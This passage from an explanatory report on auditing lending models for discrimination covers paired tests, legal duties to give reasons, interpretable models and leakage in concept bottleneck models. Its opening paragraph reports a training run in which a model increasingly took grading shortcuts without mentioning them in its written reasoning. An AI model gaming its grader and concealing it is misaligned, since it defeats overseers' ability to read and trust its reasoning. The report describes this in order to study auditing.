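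Training can make a model's written reasoning even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high grade without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too, and the model increasingly took shortcuts without mentioning them. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, and terms related to them became 61 percent less frequent, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

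If a bank penalized a lending model for writing about race, the model might stop mentioning race but still make the same decisions. Many models write no reasoning. nuFormer, for example, turns an account into a score, so an auditor has only the score to examine.

### What paired tests miss

A paired test cannot find an attribute that nobody proposes. The language model in the first step might suggest religion after reading loan applications, but it would be less likely to suggest "no payments on Saturdays" after reading 30 bank accounts. People can add their own suggestions, and an auditor with access to the network could also take candidate attributes from a sparse autoencoder, then use paired tests to see which ones change decisions.

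Changing one attribute often changes others. A different name may suggest a different social class as well as a different race. Replacing a $40 payment to a parish with one to a bookshop removes a sign of religion but adds a sign of reading. Deleting the payment leaves the customer with $40 more. Arcuschin and colleagues' quality check rejected 42 percent of the proposed attributes for reasons like this, but odd combinations still passed, such as an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

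An auditor can also change too little. In the earlier example of a segregated city, a test that changed an applicant's race but not the ZIP code would miss redlining. The auditor could change the ZIP code instead, but that might also change local house prices, which a bank may have a legitimate reason to consider. Gillis's comparison of outcomes would show the gap between the two groups without anyone having to decide which inputs to change, but it would not show whether the bank had a good reason for the gap.

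Images are harder to edit than text. To run a paired test for race on an X-ray model, an auditor would need a second image showing how the same chest, with the same disease, would look if the patient were of another race. Because the signs of race are spread across the whole image, she would not know which pixels to change. An image generator might produce a convincing second version, but she would have trouble proving that it had not changed the signs of disease. For such models, comparing error rates between groups of real patients is more practical.

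Even a well-designed test covers only the conditions in which the auditor runs it. The hiring models that Karvonen and Marks studied treated candidates almost equally until the prompt included realistic details about the employer. Arcuschin and colleagues tested hiring for only one software job, and they note that the preference for women might differ for nurses or chief executives. An auditor should therefore test with the prompts and documents the lender actually uses, and repeat the test when the lender changes them.

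## Legally required reasons and models built to provide them

Paired tests help an auditor who can run the model, but a rejected applicant usually has only the lender's letter. Both US and European law entitle her to some explanation. Other rules restrict the information a lender may use or hold the lender responsible for unequal results.

### The US duty to give reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Courts have described the duty partly as a defense against discrimination, because lenders who know they must explain a refusal have more reason not to discriminate. Knowing the reasons also lets an applicant correct a mistake or improve her finances. Regulation B does not accept "you failed to reach a qualifying score" as a reason.

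The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason.

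For scoring systems, one method the CFPB accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. Suppose the woman with 485 points on the invented scorecard needed 490. With invented averages, the comparison looks like this:

| Factor | Her points | Average points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit used | −15 | +3 | −18 |
| ZIP code | −10 | +2 | −12 |
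| Length of credit history | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | +10 | +4 | +6 |

The lender would have to give her card use and her ZIP code as reasons. These differences are also her SHAP scores, which helps explain why lenders with more complicated models use SHAP to find reasons. In this case, the duty to give reasons would let her see the simple proxy that harmed her. She would still not learn that her ZIP code was on list 2, or who else lived in the areas on that list.

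### Whether the guidance on complex models still stands

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. According to a footnote, methods for explaining a model afterward only approximate it, so the lender must be able to check the approximation.

The bureau withdrew that circular on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, including one that warned lenders about misusing the bureau's sample forms. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and gives general reasons, such as reducing the burden on companies, but does not dispute the circular's reasoning.

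The duty to give reasons remains. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) pointed out that the withdrawal left the statute, Regulation B and its official interpretations unchanged. The CFPB's 2026 amendments did not change the section on reasons either. A lender whose model prevents it from giving accurate reasons is therefore still at legal risk, but the CFPB has said it will reduce its enforcement to what the law strictly requires. Other agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs would have to do more of the enforcement. In a separate rule in May 2026, the CFPB dropped the reasons for denial from the data it will collect on small-business loans, which will make patterns in those reasons harder to find.

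### Disparate impact after July 2026

Regulation B no longer covers disparate impact. The amendments that removed it took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog. The plaintiffs in the first lawsuit against the amendments, filed in May, did not ask the court to suspend them during the case, and both sides will submit arguments until January 12, 2027. A second lawsuit, which Rouzer announced in October, is before a federal court in Massachusetts.

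The dispute is about what Congress meant. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and does not mention effects. It also argues that liability for effects could push lenders to consider race when they design their policies. *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance's complaint in the first lawsuit, cites fifty years of contrary authority from Congress, regulators and courts. A 1976 Senate report said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, but the bureau gives more weight to the act's wording. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them.

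Under the amended rule, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or hurting a protected group. An analyst who creates a feature called "payments to religious organizations" to turn away churchgoers clearly breaks the rule. If a network learns from payment descriptions to penalize the same applicants, no one designed the proxy. A lender that found the penalty in an audit and kept the model might be applying the proxy intentionally, but a plaintiff would probably have to show more than indifference. The rule may therefore treat a learned proxy more leniently than an identical one that a person designed.

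Langenbucher (2022), in *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI*, had already argued that discrimination law fits such models badly. The law's traditional idea of causation works better for a lender that uses one suspicious variable than for one whose model combines many correlated variables in a way the lender can't see. Langenbucher saw the same problem in disparate-impact law, so restoring the effects test would not remove it.

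The change also affects how much testing lenders do. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that banks will no longer have a legal duty to test their algorithms for accidental bias, and that two firms selling such testing joined the lawsuit because they expect to lose business. The old rule encouraged testing mainly by making lenders liable for unequal results even if they had not looked for them. Lenders also have little data to test with, because outside mortgages Regulation B generally bars them from asking about an applicant's race, religion or sex, except for voluntary self-tests. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes these self-tests as very uncommon and cites a suggestion that lenders fear what the data would show.

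### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated her finances as inadequate.

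The court held that she could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that rating. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the company could show how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

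The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation from anyone who uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects a person. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk, but fraud detection does not. The act also requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for possible biases. These high-risk duties were originally set to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for uses such as credit scoring, to December 2, 2027 at the latest. When lenders must comply depends on the outcome of that proposal.

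A revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from November 20, 2026, restricts inputs more directly. Lenders may not assess creditworthiness using the GDPR's special categories of data, which include religion, health and ethnic origin. A column of raw payment descriptions could easily contain all three.

EU law also covers some unequal outcomes. Langenbucher notes that a 2004 directive bans indirect sex discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, in services offered to the public, but that few loan contracts fall under it.

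The main rules demand different things:

| Rule | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| Regulation B's ban on using race, sex and similar traits as variables | Inputs |
| Regulation B's duty to explain refusals | Reasons |
| Regulation B's effects test, removed in 2026 | Outcomes |
| Fair Housing Act, for mortgages | Inputs and outcomes |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Reasons |
| AI Act's right to explanation | Reasons |
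| AI Act's duty to examine training data | Inputs |
| Revised Consumer Credit Directive's ban on sensitive data | Inputs |

### A truthful reason for a refusal based on raw payments

Suppose a US lender uses a network whose only input is raw payments, and the lender refuses the woman whose account shows payments to a parish and a clinic and a transfer to Manila. The lender could give "transaction history" as its reason. That would be true, but it would be hard to defend as specific, because it describes the model's entire input and she would learn almost nothing from it.

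The network has no feature called "irregular income," although that reason sounds much better. The lender may have chosen the phrase because it resembles what loan officers used to write. If her salary arrived on the same day every month, the reason would be false. Even if her income were irregular, the lender would not know whether that had lowered her score.

An attribution method might single out the $200 transfer. The letter could then name "Payment to Quickremit Manila", but the attribution score might be unreliable and would not show what the network had inferred from the payment.

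The lender could instead sort her payments into named categories, remove one category at a time and run the model again. If the model would have approved her without her money-transfer payments, the lender could truthfully give "payments to money-transfer services" as a reason. That reason would rest on a change in the model's decision, much like the explanation the European court suggested. Removing payments also makes her look as if she spent less, so the lender should also try replacing the transfers with other payments of the same size. Testing one category at a time could still miss some reasons, because removing two categories together might change the decision when removing either alone would not.

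This is probably the best reason available from such a model. It leaves out how or why a factor counted, which the rule allows, but a reviewer looking for discrimination would need to know that. Some nuFormer refusals would be easier to explain because the model also uses named features, such as bureau scores, which a lender could cite when they were decisive.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

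In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for using models that people can read from the start, instead of searching for a model's reasons after it has made a decision. She argued that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to a complicated model, because it would then compute the same thing and the lender could use it in place of the model. An explanation that matches the model for 90 percent of applicants is wrong about the other 10 percent, and rejected applicants can't tell which group they are in.

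Rudin also disputed the belief that readable models must be less accurate. When the data consists of meaningful, named features, simple and complicated models often perform about equally well. One example was a short list of rules for predicting whether a Florida defendant would be arrested again within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
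3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial tool. They also treat a 19-year-old man differently from a 19-year-old woman with the same record, which anyone reading the rules can see and object to.

Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of named features, where deep networks offer the least advantage. Someone must first turn raw payment data or images into features that people can read. Rudin and colleagues have built image networks that compare parts of a picture with examples from the training data, but the concept bottleneck model is the most direct attempt to rebuild a list of features.

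### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* predicts a set of named concepts from the raw input, then makes its decision using only those concepts:

raw input → named concepts → decision

A network might estimate from a year of payments whether the customer has a regular salary, pays rent on time and is taking on more debt. Those estimates would then go into a small scorecard that determines the decision. The network can be as complicated as any other, but the lender can read every input to the scorecard.

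Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One task was to identify 200 species of bird from about 12,000 photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing color and beak shape. They trained some models in two separate stages and others all at once:

| Model | Species identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.5% |
| Bottleneck, both stages trained together | 80.1% |
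| Bottleneck, stages trained separately | 76.0% |

On a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottleneck models did about as well as an ordinary network. People can also correct them. If a model wrongly labels a bird's wing as black, someone can change that label and the model will recalculate the species. A loan applicant who reads that the bank thought she had no regular salary could correct that mistake in the same way, and the duty to give reasons is meant partly to allow such corrections.

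The training data must normally include the right answer for every concept. A bank would have to pay people to label thousands of accounts, and choosing the concepts would again be feature engineering.

### Leakage

The named concepts may carry more information than their names suggest. This is called *leakage*, and it happens because the first stage usually passes on a probability instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose score for "regular salary" is above 0.95:

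| Applicant | Regular salary? | Concept score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes weekly parish payments | Yes | 0.92 | Reject |
| Makes no parish payments | Yes | 0.98 | Approve |

Both applicants have a regular salary, and the model is correct about both. But the network has learned to give churchgoers slightly lower scores, and the second stage has learned to use the difference. Training both stages together would reward this if churchgoing helped predict default in the training data. The lender's letter would give "regularity of salary" as the reason, and the woman would have no way of knowing that the score reflected her religion.

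Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model's only concepts were whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For any other digit, the correct answer to both is no, whether the digit is odd or even. Yet a classifier using the concept scores could tell odd digits from even ones much better than chance.

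The simplest fix is to round every concept score to yes or no. Both applicants in the table would then get the same answer and the same decision. Another fix is to train the second stage on correct yes-or-no labels, so that it never learns to use small differences in the scores. Koh and colleagues trained the bird model that scored 76.0 percent this way. Leakage may explain some of the jointly trained model's extra accuracy.

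In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez tried to recover the lost accuracy. Their model uses the earlier concepts to predict each yes-or-no concept, since concepts often occur together. It can also pass information that no concept covers through a side channel. This leaves less unrelated information in the named concepts, but for a reviewer looking for discrimination, the side channel is another unnamed input. A lender could switch the side channel off and count how many decisions change.

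Rounding does not guarantee that a concept has an acceptable basis. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found that concept scores were often based on parts of an image that did not match the concept. A bird model can predict the color of a hidden wing by recognizing the species. A loan model might similarly use the neighborhood where an applicant shops to predict whether she has a secure job. "No secure job" would then be a proxy for her address, even if the model rounded it.

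### Features written by language models

Language models have made named concepts much easier to extract from text, because they can answer questions about it without thousands of labeled examples. In *CHiLL*, McInerney, Young and colleagues (2023) had experts write questions about patients' medical notes. A language model answered them, and a simple linear model made predictions from the answers. The linear model performed about as well as linear models given reference versions of the same features.

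In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) let a language model choose the concepts too. Their system scores each text on those concepts and feeds the scores to a linear layer. On 12 datasets, it rivaled GPT-4 given a few examples but did worse than a version of GPT-3.5 trained for each task. Slope's named payment categories apply a similar idea to lending.

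A bank could ask a language model whether an account shows regular rent payments, store the answer and use it in a scorecard. The reviewer could then read the question behind every feature. But the model reads the whole account before answering, including the names and the parish, so these could affect the answer, and the risk is greater when the question is vague. Claude Sonnet 4's assessment of the janitor's income changed when only his ethnicity changed. If a scorecard had a feature called "credible income", that difference would affect the decision through a feature whose name looks legitimate.

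Questions with checkable answers are safer. "Did the customer pay rent in each of the last twelve months?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Is the customer responsible?" The bank could also delete names and irrelevant payments before asking, or have the language model write a program that counts rent payments, so that the same program runs on every account.

### When the named features are real

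A reviewer can check whether the listed features are the whole basis for a decision by recomputing it from them. If two applicants have identical values on the list and get different decisions, something else is reaching the model. This check catches a side channel, but it misses leakage if the list includes unrounded scores, because those scores contain the extra information.

The reviewer also has to check whether the values are accurate for each group. Suppose a manual check of sample accounts finds 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants with regular salaries, and the model recognizes the salary for 950 of the white applicants and 850 of the Black applicants. It is right 90 percent of the time overall, but it misses the salaries of three times as many Black applicants as white applicants. Even if the scorecard treats "regular salary" identically for everyone, the discrimination would be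 in the feature itself. Paired tests can help here too, if the auditor changes the applicant's name and checks each concept for changes, not only the final decision.

A short list of yes-or-no features that passes both checks gives reviewers back what they had with a scorecard, and the lender can give a rejected applicant a true reason. Like a scorecard, the list could still contain a complex proxy. To find one, the lender would need data on race or religion, which US lenders are generally not allowed to collect.
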